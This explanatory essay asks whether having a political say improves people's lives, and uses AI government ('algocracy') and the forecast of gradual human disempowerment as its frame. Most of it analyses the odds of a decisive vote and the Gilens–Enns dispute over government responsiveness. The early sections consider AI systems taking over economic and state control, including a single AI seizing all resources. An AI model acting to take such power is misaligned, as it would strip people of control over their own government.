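# Does Having a Political Say Make People's Lives Better?

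## The argument that losing a say would cost little

In a democracy, almost every adult citizen can vote and stand for office. Philosophers often call these two rights the political liberties, to distinguish them from civil liberties such as free speech. Defenders of the political liberties usually claim, among other things, that they make their holders' lives better. They argue that a government that needs votes may take more care of voters, and that an equal vote may mark its holder as anyone's equal. Some philosophers, beginning with Aristotle, have thought that a person who takes no part in public affairs misses part of a good life. Others doubt all of this. They point out that a citizen of a large country has almost no effect on what its government does, and that plenty of people who ignore politics seem to live well.

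The doubt matters more now that governments could hand decisions to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in each. Some writers on AI accept that forecast and agree that the loss would be bad for humanity as a whole, but suspect that most individuals would hardly notice it.

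The argument starts from how little influence most people already have. Take a woman with a middling job in a rich democracy. If she quits, her employer hires somebody much like her. Her shopping doesn't move prices. She can't prevent recessions, and she sometimes loses her job in one. Her vote almost never decides anything, perhaps because she lives in a district that one party always wins, and the politician she votes for may drop his promises once in office. Engineers she has never met wrote the software that picks what she watches in the evening, and she had no say in the spread of smartphones. Her children will probably grow up to disagree with her about many things. Even powerful people mostly have power in only one area. A minister can change a tax but can do very little about a new technology, and a technology billionaire has little control over the world economy.

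Yet she is fairly happy. She likes some of her work, she has her family and friends, and none of that requires her to have a say in how the world is run. If human officials, bankers and engineers already decide things without consulting her, it is not obvious why she should mind when AI systems take over their jobs.

Confined to politics, the little-influence argument runs like this:

- **P1.** Citizens of existing democracies have almost no influence on government.
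- **P2.** Most of them live reasonably good lives.
- **P3.** So influence adds little to welfare (how well a life goes for the person living it), beyond perhaps a feeling.
- **P4.** Government by AI would remove no more than the influence they have now.
- **Conclusion.** The change would not by itself make their lives much worse.

P3 does not strictly follow from P1 and P2. People could live well with very little influence and live better with more. Citizens may also have an effect when they act together, and that effect may be one reason their lives go well. Someone who never had a measles jab, in a town where everybody else had one, may stay healthy all her life, but she'd be wrong to conclude that the vaccine does little for her health. P3 depends on whether political influence works the same way, which P1 and P2 don't settle.

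### The conditions

Nobody sensible claims that people would do fine under just any AI government, and the argument's proponents attach conditions.

For the argument to hold, people must still have an income. If AI systems do nearly all the work, wages mostly disappear, and people have to live on returns from capital they own or on transfers from whoever is in charge. The AIs must also be at least moderately aligned, meaning that their aims include the good of the people they govern. Proponents think this condition may not be very hard to meet, since human governments often serve the typical citizen badly too. Finally, a single AI must not end up controlling all resources. It would have no reason to leave people any of them unless its makers had got its values right, so alignment would have to be close to perfect.

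Proponents are more hopeful if there are many AIs. Only some of the AIs would need to be charitable, because supporting every living human would be cheap for an economy that had spread beyond the Earth. AIs might also respect existing property rights because they need shared rules for dealing with one another, and as the human share of the economy shrank, there would be less reason to steal it. Proponents concede that fierce enough competition among the AIs would eliminate any spending on people. They suggest that AIs might be unusually good at cooperating and that distances in space would shield them from each other, but they present this only as a possibility.

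They also draw a parallel with European aristocrats, who lost their political power through industrialisation but whose descendants live longer and more comfortably than the ancestors who ran the country. The poor of rich countries live far better than the poor of the eighteenth century, supported by transfers from a richer society rather than by inherited capital.

The parallel is weaker than it looks. Descendants of aristocrats lost their privileges but mostly became ordinary voters, so they went from a large share of power to an equal share, not to none. The poor gained the vote over roughly the period in which the transfers grew. Their votes may have had nothing to do with that growth, but if they helped, the example counts against the argument. The income condition has the same problem, because people who live on transfers depend on a political decision to keep paying them, and voting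 is one of the few ways dependants in a democracy can influence that decision. So the conditions assume that somebody will keep treating people well after they have lost the means to insist on it. The argument shows at most that if AI rulers treated people well, losing a say would not in itself make their lives much worse.

### A vote on a bridge

A small example can distinguish several meanings of "influence." A town of 2,001 voters holds a binding vote on whether to build a bridge. Dana votes yes, the measure passes 1,201 to 800, and the council builds the bridge.

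Individual influence is the difference that one citizen's vote or act makes to what government does. Dana had none, since the council would have built the bridge even if she had stayed at home. Her vote would have decided the matter only if the other 2,000 people had split evenly. Collective influence is the difference that citizens' votes and opinions make together. In this town, the votes together fully determined the result, because the council would not have built the bridge if 201 of the yes voters had voted no.

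Now suppose the town holds no vote. A regional engineer orders the bridge because lorries need it, and 1,201 of the 2,001 residents happen to want one. Policy matches opinion just as well as before, although the residents had no influence on it. This is correspondence, a match between what government does and what people want, whether or not their wishes affected the decision.

Or suppose the town does vote, but the mayor signed the building contract a week earlier and would have gone ahead whatever the result. Dana walks home pleased, thinking she helped decide. She has a sense of agency, the feeling of influencing what happens. People can have this feeling whether or not they have real influence.

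Suppose the town is under algocracy, government in which AI systems make binding decisions on their own judgment of the common good. The AI studies the traffic and accident records and builds the bridge. Dana had almost no individual influence to begin with, so it would be strange for her to grieve over losing it, but the residents together had full control over the town's decisions and now have none. As long as the AI judges well, correspondence survives, and nobody can see any difference on the day the bridge opens. The difference shows later, if the residents come to hate the toll and the AI doesn't agree with them.

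So P1 and P4 can be about the influence of each citizen or of all citizens together. The argument sounds most convincing when P1 is about the individual and the conclusion is about everybody. If both premises are about individuals, they are close to true, but then the argument covers only what Dana loses when she alone loses her vote, and AI government would take everyone's. If they are about citizens together, they bear on the right question, but P1 is no longer obvious. It then claims that real democracies resemble the town with the crooked mayor, where people vote and the result changes nothing. That may be partly true, but finding out takes evidence about actual governments.

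Citizens give mixed answers about how much influence they have. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed people in 33 of its member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. According to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), 68% of respondents think voting has a moderate or significant influence on what government does. Only 31% are confident that their political system lets people like them have a say, and 52% are not. Switzerland, at 65%, is the only country where more than half are confident of this. Asked what stands in the way, 40% chose the answer that elected officials do not care what people like them want.

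The OECD concludes from the gap between 68% and 31% that voting is no longer enough to make people feel heard. Some of the gap may come from the different answer scales. The 68% includes everyone who chose "moderate" or "significant", while the 31% includes those who picked 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Both questions asked about "people like you", so neither measures how much effect a respondent thinks her own vote has. Both also measure perception, which is evidence about the sense of agency and only indirectly about influence. Still, the perception is linked to trust in government. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), the share of people who trust their national government is 47 percentage points higher among those who feel they have a say than among those who don't.

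### Valuable to whom?

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2012), in *Political Liberty*, drew a similar line between the one and the many, long before anyone applied it to AI. He separated four questions about the rights to vote and to run for office:

1. Are these rights valuable to the individual who holds them?
2. Are they valuable in the aggregate?
3. Does the typical holder in fact value them?
4. Does justice entitle every adult citizen to them?

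Political liberties might be of little use to each person who holds them and still be of great use to all. The freedom to do research in physics is similar. Most people have no talent for physics, so the freedom is worth little to them personally, but they still benefit from living in a society where everyone has it. A person can also have a right to something that is worth nothing to him. A thief who takes unwanted junk from Brennan's basement still wrongs him. Brennan also distinguishes whether people value their vote, which is a question for surveys, from whether they have good reason to value it.

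Brennan considers only how valuable the political liberties are to the individual who holds them, and argues that for most people the value is small. He takes seven reasons that philosophers have given for thinking otherwise, tries to show that each one fails, and infers that there is probably no eighth. One is that the vote secures better government, which he rejects partly because a single ballot so rarely decides an election. Another is that the vote secures respect, and he likens it to a red scarf that a government hands out as a badge of membership. He allows that if justice requires democracy, and living in a just society is good for each person, then the political liberties are valuable to her as part of that justice.

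Brennan asks how bad it would be for a random person to lose her political liberties while everyone else kept theirs. An AI government that abolished elections would take these liberties from everyone at once, and the physics comparison shows how much this changes. A woman with no gift for physics loses almost nothing if she alone is banned from doing it, but if everyone is banned, she loses whatever the physicists would have discovered. So even if Brennan is right on every point, the little-influence argument still needs its own answer to the question of aggregate value, which he expressly sets aside.

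### What counts as a good life

P2 has decent support, at least if people are good judges of their own lives. According to Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026), 83% of respondents in the European Parliament's spring poll were satisfied with their quality of life. Among those who struggle to pay their bills most of the time, only 40% were, so "most" leaves out many people, and the condition about income matters a great deal. In the United States, according to Gallup figures in Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* (2026), 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal life and 12% with the system of government. Both are record lows for Democrats, but the gap is roughly what we would expect if P2 and P3 were true.

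International rankings are less useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Finland had come first in the World Happiness Report for the ninth year running, with Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Norway also in the top ten. All five are democracies. A supporter of the argument could point out that people there are content with negligible individual influence, while an opponent could reply that their governments still have to answer to them. The ranking is consistent with both views.

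All of this measures satisfaction, which may not be the same as welfare. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, and each has different implications for the value of a political say.

- **Hedonism.** A life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A political say is then worth only what it adds to people's experience, directly or through better policy, and a convincing illusion of a say would feel just as good.
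- **Desire theories.** A life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, in fact and not merely in appearance. A say is then good for those who want one, and a sham vote leaves that desire unfulfilled even if nobody ever finds out.
- **Objective list theories.** Some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even apart from pleasure and desire. If a share in government belongs on the list, losing it harms even a contented person who never thinks about politics.

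The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a well-known test for the first of these, a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your ever suspecting that they weren't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and many readers agree, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hedonists answer that such intuitions may be unreliable, and the dispute remains open. It bears on the phrase "beyond perhaps a feeling" in P3. For a hedonist, the feeling of having a say is the only part of the say itself that could matter to welfare, whereas someone who refuses the machine has a reason to ask whether the feeling is accurate.

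The list theories don't settle the question in favour of voting either. Some of them include autonomy, meaning a person's reflective control over her own life, but a vote, as Brennan stresses, is a small amount of power over everyone's. A further argument is needed to connect the two. On hybrid theories, a good thing benefits a person only if she enjoys it or wants it. Self-government could then be a real part of the good life for a keen town councillor and worth nothing in itself to her bored neighbour, though he might still be worse off without elections if the council then stopped mending his road.

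## What a single vote can change

Dana's vote on the bridge changed nothing, but she could know that only after the council counted the ballots. Beforehand, there was some chance that the other 2,000 voters would split evenly and leave the decision to her. Whether P1 is true of one citizen depends on how large that chance is and how much it is worth to her.

### The chance of deciding

In an invented example with more voters, a city holds a referendum on a new hospital, and the measure fails if there is a tie. One woman is deciding whether to vote yes or stay home. Another 1,000,000 people will certainly vote, so her vote changes the result only if exactly 500,000 of them vote yes.

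Nobody knows the result in advance, but polls allow a forecast, which is a curve over all the possible yes shares that is higher where the result is more likely. The height of the curve at a given share is its density there. A million voters can produce 1,000,001 different counts, so neighbouring shares lie one millionth apart, and the chance of any exact share is about the density at that share times one millionth. With *n* other voters and a forecast density *f*:

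chance of deciding ≈ *f*(½) ÷ *n*

Suppose the forecast is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the yes share has roughly a two-thirds chance of landing between 48% and 52%. The height of a bell curve at its centre is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20. Dividing by the 1,000,000 voters gives her a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the result. As a rough check, the 40,000 possible counts between 48% and 52% share about 68% of the probability. That averages 1 in 59,000 each, and counts near the middle are more likely than those near the edges.

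If the forecast is instead centred on 54%, an even split is two standard deviations away. The curve there is only 13.5% of its peak height, so her chance falls to about 1 in 370,000. If the forecast is centred on 60%, her chance is about 1 in 13 billion. The number of voters matters, but how lopsided the race is can matter far more.

In American presidential elections, most states give all their Electoral College votes to whoever wins the state. A blog post, *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), points out that a voter could break a tie in her state without changing who becomes president, since the winner might not need that state. To estimate the chance that one vote would decide the election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chance that a state would be needed to win by the chance that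 its vote would be tied if so. A week before the 2008 election, their estimate was about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

For 2016, a forecaster who posts as pakremp applied the same method and got 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 7 billion in California and 1 in 30 billion in Oklahoma. Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* uses Nate Silver's forecast. An extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning by about 2 points, so one extra vote there raised it by about 1 in 3.4 million. The average American vote had about an eighth of that effect. These estimates depend on what a forecaster knows at the time, and when Neyman redid the Pennsylvania one a week before the election, it rose to about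 1 in 1 million because the race had stayed close and less could still change.

### Two cents and forty thousand dollars

Suppose the hospital would be worth $1,000 to each of the city's 2 million residents. In the close race, the woman's vote has a 1 in 50,000 chance of bringing her that $1,000, so its expected value to her is 2 cents. It has the same chance of bringing $2 billion to the city as a whole, so its expected value to the city is $40,000. With the forecast at 54%, the expected values fall to about a quarter of a cent and $5,400.

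The $40,000 is spread across 2 million people, so she can expect to gain only 2 cents herself, which doesn't make up for the walk to the polling station. But if she cares about the whole city, few other half-hours of her week would do as much good.

In *Voting as a rational choice*, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that rationality doesn't require selfishness, and that it can be rational to vote in a close, high-stakes election if you care about other people. In a letter printed in Salon's *Voting* (2008), Gelman conceded that it is irrational to vote for the sake of a possible $300 tax cut for yourself, but not necessarily for the sake of the country. But in an essay for the American Statistical Association, he told readers in Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts that a presidential vote might not be worth their time, though they probably had close local races.

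P1 is weakest for local votes. If the forecast for Dana's bridge vote had centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, she would have had about a 1 in 250 chance of deciding it, so if the bridge was worth $1,000 to her, her vote would have been worth $4. Some people can also influence elections by donating. Neyman guesses that campaigns can gain an extra swing-state vote for about $1,000, and that each such vote raises a candidate's chance of winning the presidency by 1 in 6 million. If that price held for large sums, a donor with $10 million to spend could raise a candidate's chance by about 1 in 600. P1's claim of "almost no influence" seems right for the ordinary voter in a national election, at least if we measure influence by what it brings her.

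On a desire theory of welfare, a woman who badly wants the city to have a hospital benefits when it gets one, even if she never falls ill. Her stake may then be much larger than $1,000, but the hospital would have to be worth $1 million to her for her vote to be worth $20.

### Brennan's objection and the replies

Brennan applies this kind of reasoning to what he calls the Outcomes Argument. It holds that the rights to vote and run for office are valuable to you because government will not respond to your interests unless you have them, and you benefit when it does respond. On this view, politicians have to compete for your vote and behave well enough to keep you from running against them. Brennan replies that the right to vote is an opportunity to cast votes, so its value as a means depends partly on what those votes can achieve, and a single vote in a large election achieves almost nothing.

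A vote that doesn't break a tie could still matter by adding to a large margin of victory, which lets the winner claim a mandate and pass more of her programme. But Brennan thinks one vote is no more likely to turn a bare win into a mandate than to turn a loss into a win, and that if mandates come in degrees, one vote strengthens a mandate by a negligible amount.

He is right about the voter's own interests, but a small benefit to each resident adds up across a population, just as a small chance of a benefit does. Suppose 100,000 extra yes votes would get the hospital built faster, and that this is worth $200 to each resident. Then each extra vote is worth, on average, a fifth of a cent to the person who casts it and $4,000 to the city, even if the race was never close.

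Brennan also makes a stronger claim, that a typical vote is nearly worthless even when we count the benefits to everybody. In his example, electing a financial wizard would be worth $33 billion to the common good. He assumes that 122,293,322 people vote and that each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. He calculates that a vote for her has an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, traces this number to a bad forecast. Brennan's model treats each voter as an independent toss of the same slightly biased coin. Over 122 million tosses, the favorite's share has a standard deviation of less than 0.005 percentage points, so a tie is about 110 standard deviations from the expected 50.5%. The model gives the underdog about the same chance of winning as a one-in-a-million event has of happening 442 times in a row. No pollster is that sure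 of a race at 50.5%. If each voter is instead exactly 50% likely to choose either candidate, the same model values the vote at over $1 million.

A real election casts doubt on the model. Ord notes in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) that in 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

Barnett replaces the coin model with two weaker assumptions. The first is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The second is that if she fails to win a majority, she has at least an even chance of coming within ten points of her opponent. He finds that in American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the favourites who lost came within ten points of their opponents in 11 cases out of 12.

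If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning and there are a million other voters, there is at least a 5% chance that the leader gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible counts, and an exact tie is at least as likely as any other, so the chance of a tie is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 1 million. In general, the chance is at least 10*u*/*N*, where *u* is the underdog's chance of winning and *N* is the number of citizens.

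A chance of about 1/*N* is important because the public benefit grows in proportion to *N*, which cancels out the shrinking chance. Barnett concludes that voting does more good than it costs whenever the chance is at least 1/*N* and the better result is worth, per citizen, more than twice the cost of voting. The benefit must be twice the cost because he assumes that a coin toss settles ties, so a vote that breaks a tie turns an even chance into a win. He thinks the second condition often holds. The US government collects about $10,000 in tax per citizen each year, so if one president spent it 5% more efficiently than the other, the difference would be $500 per citizen. In Brennan's financial wizard example, a vote is worth at least $134.92 if the chance is at least 1/*N*.

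Ord assumes only that the forecast has a single peak, and gets a lower floor of 2*p*/*n*, where *p* is the underdog's chance of winning and *n* is the number of other voters. Neither floor helps much in a safe seat. Gelman (2024) writes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that the chance of a presidential tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million.

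Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept most of this but doubt Barnett's first assumption. Pollsters may or may not have missed a whole group of voters, and there may or may not be a terrorist attack just before polling day that moves a block of votes. Vote shares of 52% and 48% might then both be more likely than 50%, where a single vote could change the result.

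How much this matters depends on the depth of the dip. Suppose the forecast in the city has two equal humps, at 48% and 52%. If each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the woman's chance is about 1 in 185,000, still well above one in a million. If each has a standard deviation of half a point, it is about 1 in 37 million. Few forecasters could honestly claim that much precision about each scenario, so the objection probably lowers the estimates in some elections, but not to anything like Brennan's number.

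Brennan and Christopher Freiman have raised a worry that seems more serious, which is that the voter may be wrong about which side is better. Liron and Enoch set this aside. If she is 60% sure that the hospital is a good idea, and a wrong vote would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the $40,000 falls to $8,000. If she is only guessing, it falls to zero.

Someone might also refuse to consider such tiny chances. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who sketched this defence of voting in 1984, asked what would happen if nuclear engineers did the same. If every component of a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe, engineers with many components and many reactors who ignored chances that small would soon face a catastrophe. Barnett does not think this settles the question, and a voter might reply that she votes only a few dozen times in her life,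 so she will almost certainly never decide an election. But ignoring small chances fails for the engineers because many components carry the risk at once, and in an election many people vote at once.

None of these replies saves the Outcomes Argument as Brennan states it, because that argument is about what the right to vote is worth to the person who holds it. The replies show that a vote can be worth a good deal to other people, but the woman in the city still gets only 2 cents from hers. Barnett agrees that a wholly self-interested person would hardly ever have reason to vote.

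### From one vote to all of them

P1 is therefore true of most individuals. But AI government would take the vote from everybody, so the little-influence argument must also infer that votes do not matter from the premise that no one vote matters. This inference is invalid because what is true of each member of a group need not be true of the group, as with the yes voters in Dana's town.

Voters together completely control the result of a majority vote, however many of them there are, and the more people share that control, the less each one has. A single voter's tiny chance of deciding the result is therefore no sign that votes together do little. If the city doubled in size and the forecast stayed the same, the woman's chance would halve, but the voters together would still have complete control.

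The calculation of her chance assumes that the vote count decides the outcome. A commenter on Gelman's post imagines an intelligence officer who discovers, the day before an election, that a foreign power controls the voting machines. Her chance of casting the deciding vote drops to zero, however close the polls are. It is also zero in the town with the crooked mayor. One in 50,000 and zero both feel like "no influence" to the person voting, but the voters govern only in the first case.

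A person can therefore lose far more when everyone loses the vote than when she alone does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the city faces a choice like the hospital. Suppose also that its voters pick the better option 60% of the time, while officials who never face a vote would pick it 50% of the time. If the woman alone loses her vote, she loses 2 cents. If everybody does, the chance of the better option falls by 10 points, and she loses $100, or 5,000 times as much. Nearly all of that loss comes from other people losing their votes.

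If AI rulers picked the better option 70% of the time, she would gain $100 instead. So we can't tell from the 2 cents whether algocracy would be better or worse. P4 has this flaw if what AI government would remove is measured by each citizen's current influence. The argument works only if P1 is true of real voters as a group, and that depends on how closely policy follows what the public wants.

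## Whether governments follow what the public wants

If voters as a group have almost no influence, real governments behave like the crooked mayor. The best-known evidence that voters have so little influence comes from the United States, where the political scientist Martin Gilens compared what Americans told pollsters they wanted with what their government then did.

### 1,779 proposals

Gilens and his assistants searched national polls for questions that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They kept 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002, leaving out constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and proposals with an unclear outcome. For each one, Gilens estimated support at the tenth, fiftieth and ninetieth percentiles of income (the poor, the middle and the affluent). In 2012, households at those levels had incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and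 $146,000. The assistants then checked news reports and government records to see whether the government had made the change within four years.

Gilens estimated responsiveness, or how much more likely a government is to adopt a policy as public support for it rises. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he concluded that the American government responds to the public, but mostly to its richest members. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power* (2012), a summary for a political science blog, he wrote that the middle class and the poor are essentially unrepresented unless they agree with the well-off. He also found that responsiveness was stronger and more equal under some less typical conditions.

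Gilens and Benjamin Page added organised interest groups in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They recorded where powerful lobbies and industries stood on each proposal and estimated the effect of each set of opinions while holding the others constant. Their coefficients measure how steeply the chance of adoption rises with support, with zero meaning no rise. On its own, middle-income opinion predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included the affluent and the interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and the interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56.

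When the other groups were neutral, the government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. It adopted around 30% of changes whether hardly any or nearly all middle-income people favoured them. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence."

Gilens and Page's claim is about independent influence, and they do not think that ordinary people always lose. Middle-income people and the affluent often want the same things, so the middle often gets its way. But Gilens and Page argue that the affluent cause these results and the middle benefits by luck, which they call "democracy by coincidence." Policy matches what the middle wants without being influenced by it, as when the regional engineer builds a bridge that the residents happen to want.

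They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. When a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, it happened about 30% of the time. Even when 80% wanted it, it happened only about 43% of the time.

If average citizens have no influence of their own, P1 is close to true for most Americans collectively as well as individually. Many people have taken the finding that way. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research and 26 *New York Times* articles that mention it. But he thinks the result is largely a statistical accident.

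### Keeping only the disagreements

When the poor and the affluent want the same policy, its adoption doesn't show which group the government was listening to. Gilens therefore did a second analysis using only proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, there were 723 such proposals. The coefficient relating support to adoption was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. As support among the affluent rose from 30% to 70%, the chance of adoption rose from about 24% to 41%. The same rise in support among the poor went with an increase from about 34% to 35%.

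Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that looking only at disagreements gives the wrong answer, even though it seems like common sense. Four invented policies, adapted from a reader's comment on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."*, illustrate the problem. Suppose a government gives the poor and the rich equal weight, so that the chance of adopting a policy is the average of the two groups' support for it.

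| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption | Chance after a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tax on bread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A cut in inheritance tax | 30% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| A higher minimum wage | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Repairing old bridges | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

We set up the example so that each group has half the say. If we compare only the two policies on which the groups disagree, the inheritance tax and the minimum wage, the poor appear to have no influence, because their support rises from 30% to 70% while the chance of adoption stays at 50%. By the same reasoning, the rich appear to have none either.

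The last column adds another factor, such as business lobbying, that helps the kinds of policy rich people tend to like. It adds 10 points to the chance of policies the rich prefer more than the poor do, and subtracts 10 from the chance of those they prefer less. For the two disputed policies, the chance now falls from 60% to 40% as support among the poor grows, and rises from 40% to 60% as support among the rich grows. So the government seems to follow the rich and do the opposite of what the poor want.

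Adding two more policies produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. If 40% of the poor and 80% of the rich want a cut in capital gains tax, and 80% of the poor and 40% of the rich want more public housing, then with the 10-point shift these policies' chances are 70% and 50%. For the two tax cuts, which the rich prefer, the chance rises from 60% to 70% as support among the poor rises from 30% to 40%. For the minimum wage and public housing, which the poor prefer, the chance rises from 40% to 50% as support among the poor rises from 70% to 80%. But across all four policies, the trend is downward, because those with little support among the poor have the better chances.

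Enns finds the same pattern in Gilens's data. Proposals with support at least 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor can't have more than 90% support among the poor, and proposals with the opposite gap can't have less than 10%. Choosing proposals this way therefore pushes the first group towards low support among the poor and the second towards high support. The first group is also larger, and the government adopts its proposals more often. Within each group, the chance of adoption rises with support among the poor, but when the groups are combined, the relationship is flat.

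He checked this in several ways. First he generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real one. In these, the opinions of the poor and the affluent had the same effect on policy, 0.164 each, and proposals that the affluent preferred had a better chance of being adopted to start with, as they do in the real data. When he applied Gilens's method, the typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's results.

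Next, he trimmed the real data until both kinds of proposal had the same spread of support. The estimate for the poor rose to 0.44 and the one for the affluent fell to 0.31. Finally, he kept all 723 proposals but added a group intercept, a term for whether the affluent liked a proposal more than the poor did, which allows the two kinds to have different starting chances. With this term, the estimate for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

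The correction is less convincing for middle-income people. Their estimate rose from −0.01 to 0.25 but was still compatible with zero, partly because they and the affluent differed by that much on only 322 proposals.

The method also produces odd results for other groups. Ruben Mathisen applied it to men and women and found that American policy moved against what women wanted, with a coefficient of −0.22. Women are more than half of the population and vote more than men, so it would be strange if politicians acted against their wishes for decades. Adding the group intercept changes the coefficient to 0.38.

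### Do the rich rule anyway?

Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changes the politics much. Enns's own analysis still shows that proposals do better when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Going by Enns's coefficients, a proposal that half of the poor support has about a 20% chance of adoption when the affluent like it clearly less than the poor do, and about a 45% chance when they like it clearly more. Gelman thought this sounded close to what people had already taken from Gilens.

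The invented policies support Gelman here. A government that gave the rich three times the weight of the poor would produce exactly the last column of the table. For the inheritance tax, three quarters of 70 plus one quarter of 30 is 60, and the same weights match the other three policies. So the 10-point shift could come from the greater influence of the rich, or from a separate force that happens to favour the same things they do. Enns's artificial datasets include a shift like this, so they are a case of "equal influence" only if the shift doesn't come from the influence of the rich. Policies on which rich and poor disagree by different amounts could in principle help to distinguish the two explanations, because the effect of extra weight would grow with the disagreement while a fixed shift would stay the same.

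But on either reading, the poor in the example have some influence. Even a government that gives them a quarter of the weight responds to them, yet Gilens's method would still show it doing the opposite of what they want.

One of Enns's two main answers to Gelman is that officials can't be following the difference between the groups' opinions, because they don't know how much more the affluent like each proposal than the poor do. If they did know, they would surely look for proposals that were popular with both. Something else must help the proposals that the affluent like more, perhaps lobbies, the extremely rich or the officials' own opinions.

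Enns also argues that the help may not be an advantage to the affluent. In 1986, 17% of them wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, by $700 million, and in 1989 the same share wanted a bigger defence budget. Among the poor, 6% wanted the Medicare cut and 30% wanted the bigger defence budget, so Enns's lines give the cut a better chance of being adopted. It is hard to see how this helps the affluent, most of whom opposed both.

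One commenter on Gelman's post did see it as an advantage for the affluent. Perhaps it isn't, but it is hardly good for the poor. At the other end of the scale, 81% of the affluent wanted to end a tax penalty on married couples, and the same share wanted aid for students who couldn't afford college. The lines imply better odds for the tax change, which 52% of the poor supported, than for the student aid, which 94% of them supported.

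Gelman also thought that people had always understood claims like "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as relative. He pointed to the recent election for mayor of New York, in which rich donors could not get Andrew Cuomo elected. Enns replied that much of the press coverage took the claim literally, and that if it were literally true, the general public could do nothing. The podcast Strength In Numbers introduced Enns's paper by saying that one of the most famous papers in political science "appears to be fatally flawed." That seems fair for the claim that most people have no influence, which is the version P1 depends on, but too harsh for the claim that influence is unequal.

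### What the corrected data can't show

Enns warns against concluding from the similar corrected estimates for the rich and the poor (0.33 and 0.31) that the government listens to both equally. The groups tend to support the same proposals, so a government that followed only one of them would seem to follow both. Across the whole dataset, support among the affluent has a correlation of 0.94 with support among the middle and 0.84 with support among the poor (1 would be a perfect match). Even among the 723 disputed proposals, the correlation between the affluent and the poor is 0.60.

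Enns tested this with additional artificial data. In each version, he chose whose opinions affected policy, then estimated each group's influence with the group intercept included.

| Whose opinions affect policy | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Only the poor | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Real data | 0.33 | 0.31 |

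The real results fit all three explanations about equally well. Gilens's method could wrongly show that the government ignored the poor, and the corrected method could wrongly show that it listened to them.

The 2014 analysis by Gilens and Page used all 1,779 proposals, not just those on which income groups disagreed, so Simpson's paradox doesn't explain its result. One weakness is that the wording of a poll, or the news that week, can push everyone's answers in the same direction and make income groups look more alike than they are. Without a correction for this shared error, the model estimates the influence of the middle-income group at −0.93 and of the affluent at 1.66, which Gilens and Page themselves call implausible. They estimated the shared error from 161 sets of similar questions and removed it, which gave 0.03 and 0.76.

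Enns thinks they removed too much. Two polls can differ because they reached different people, because people changed their minds, or because the questions asked about different things. For example, Gilens paired a question about making privacy violations a crime with one about putting companies out of business for such violations. Somebody could sensibly support one and oppose the other.

Enns tried 3,744 smaller corrections. In 12% of them, the poor or the middle had a clear positive influence. More than half gave either that result or a clear negative influence of the kind Gilens considers implausible. When Enns instead corrected for random error, using Gilens's own estimates of how reliable the measures are, the estimated influence was 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the affluent. These results give no reason to believe that the affluent have no influence. The model is too sensitive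 to the choice of correction to show which groups have influence.

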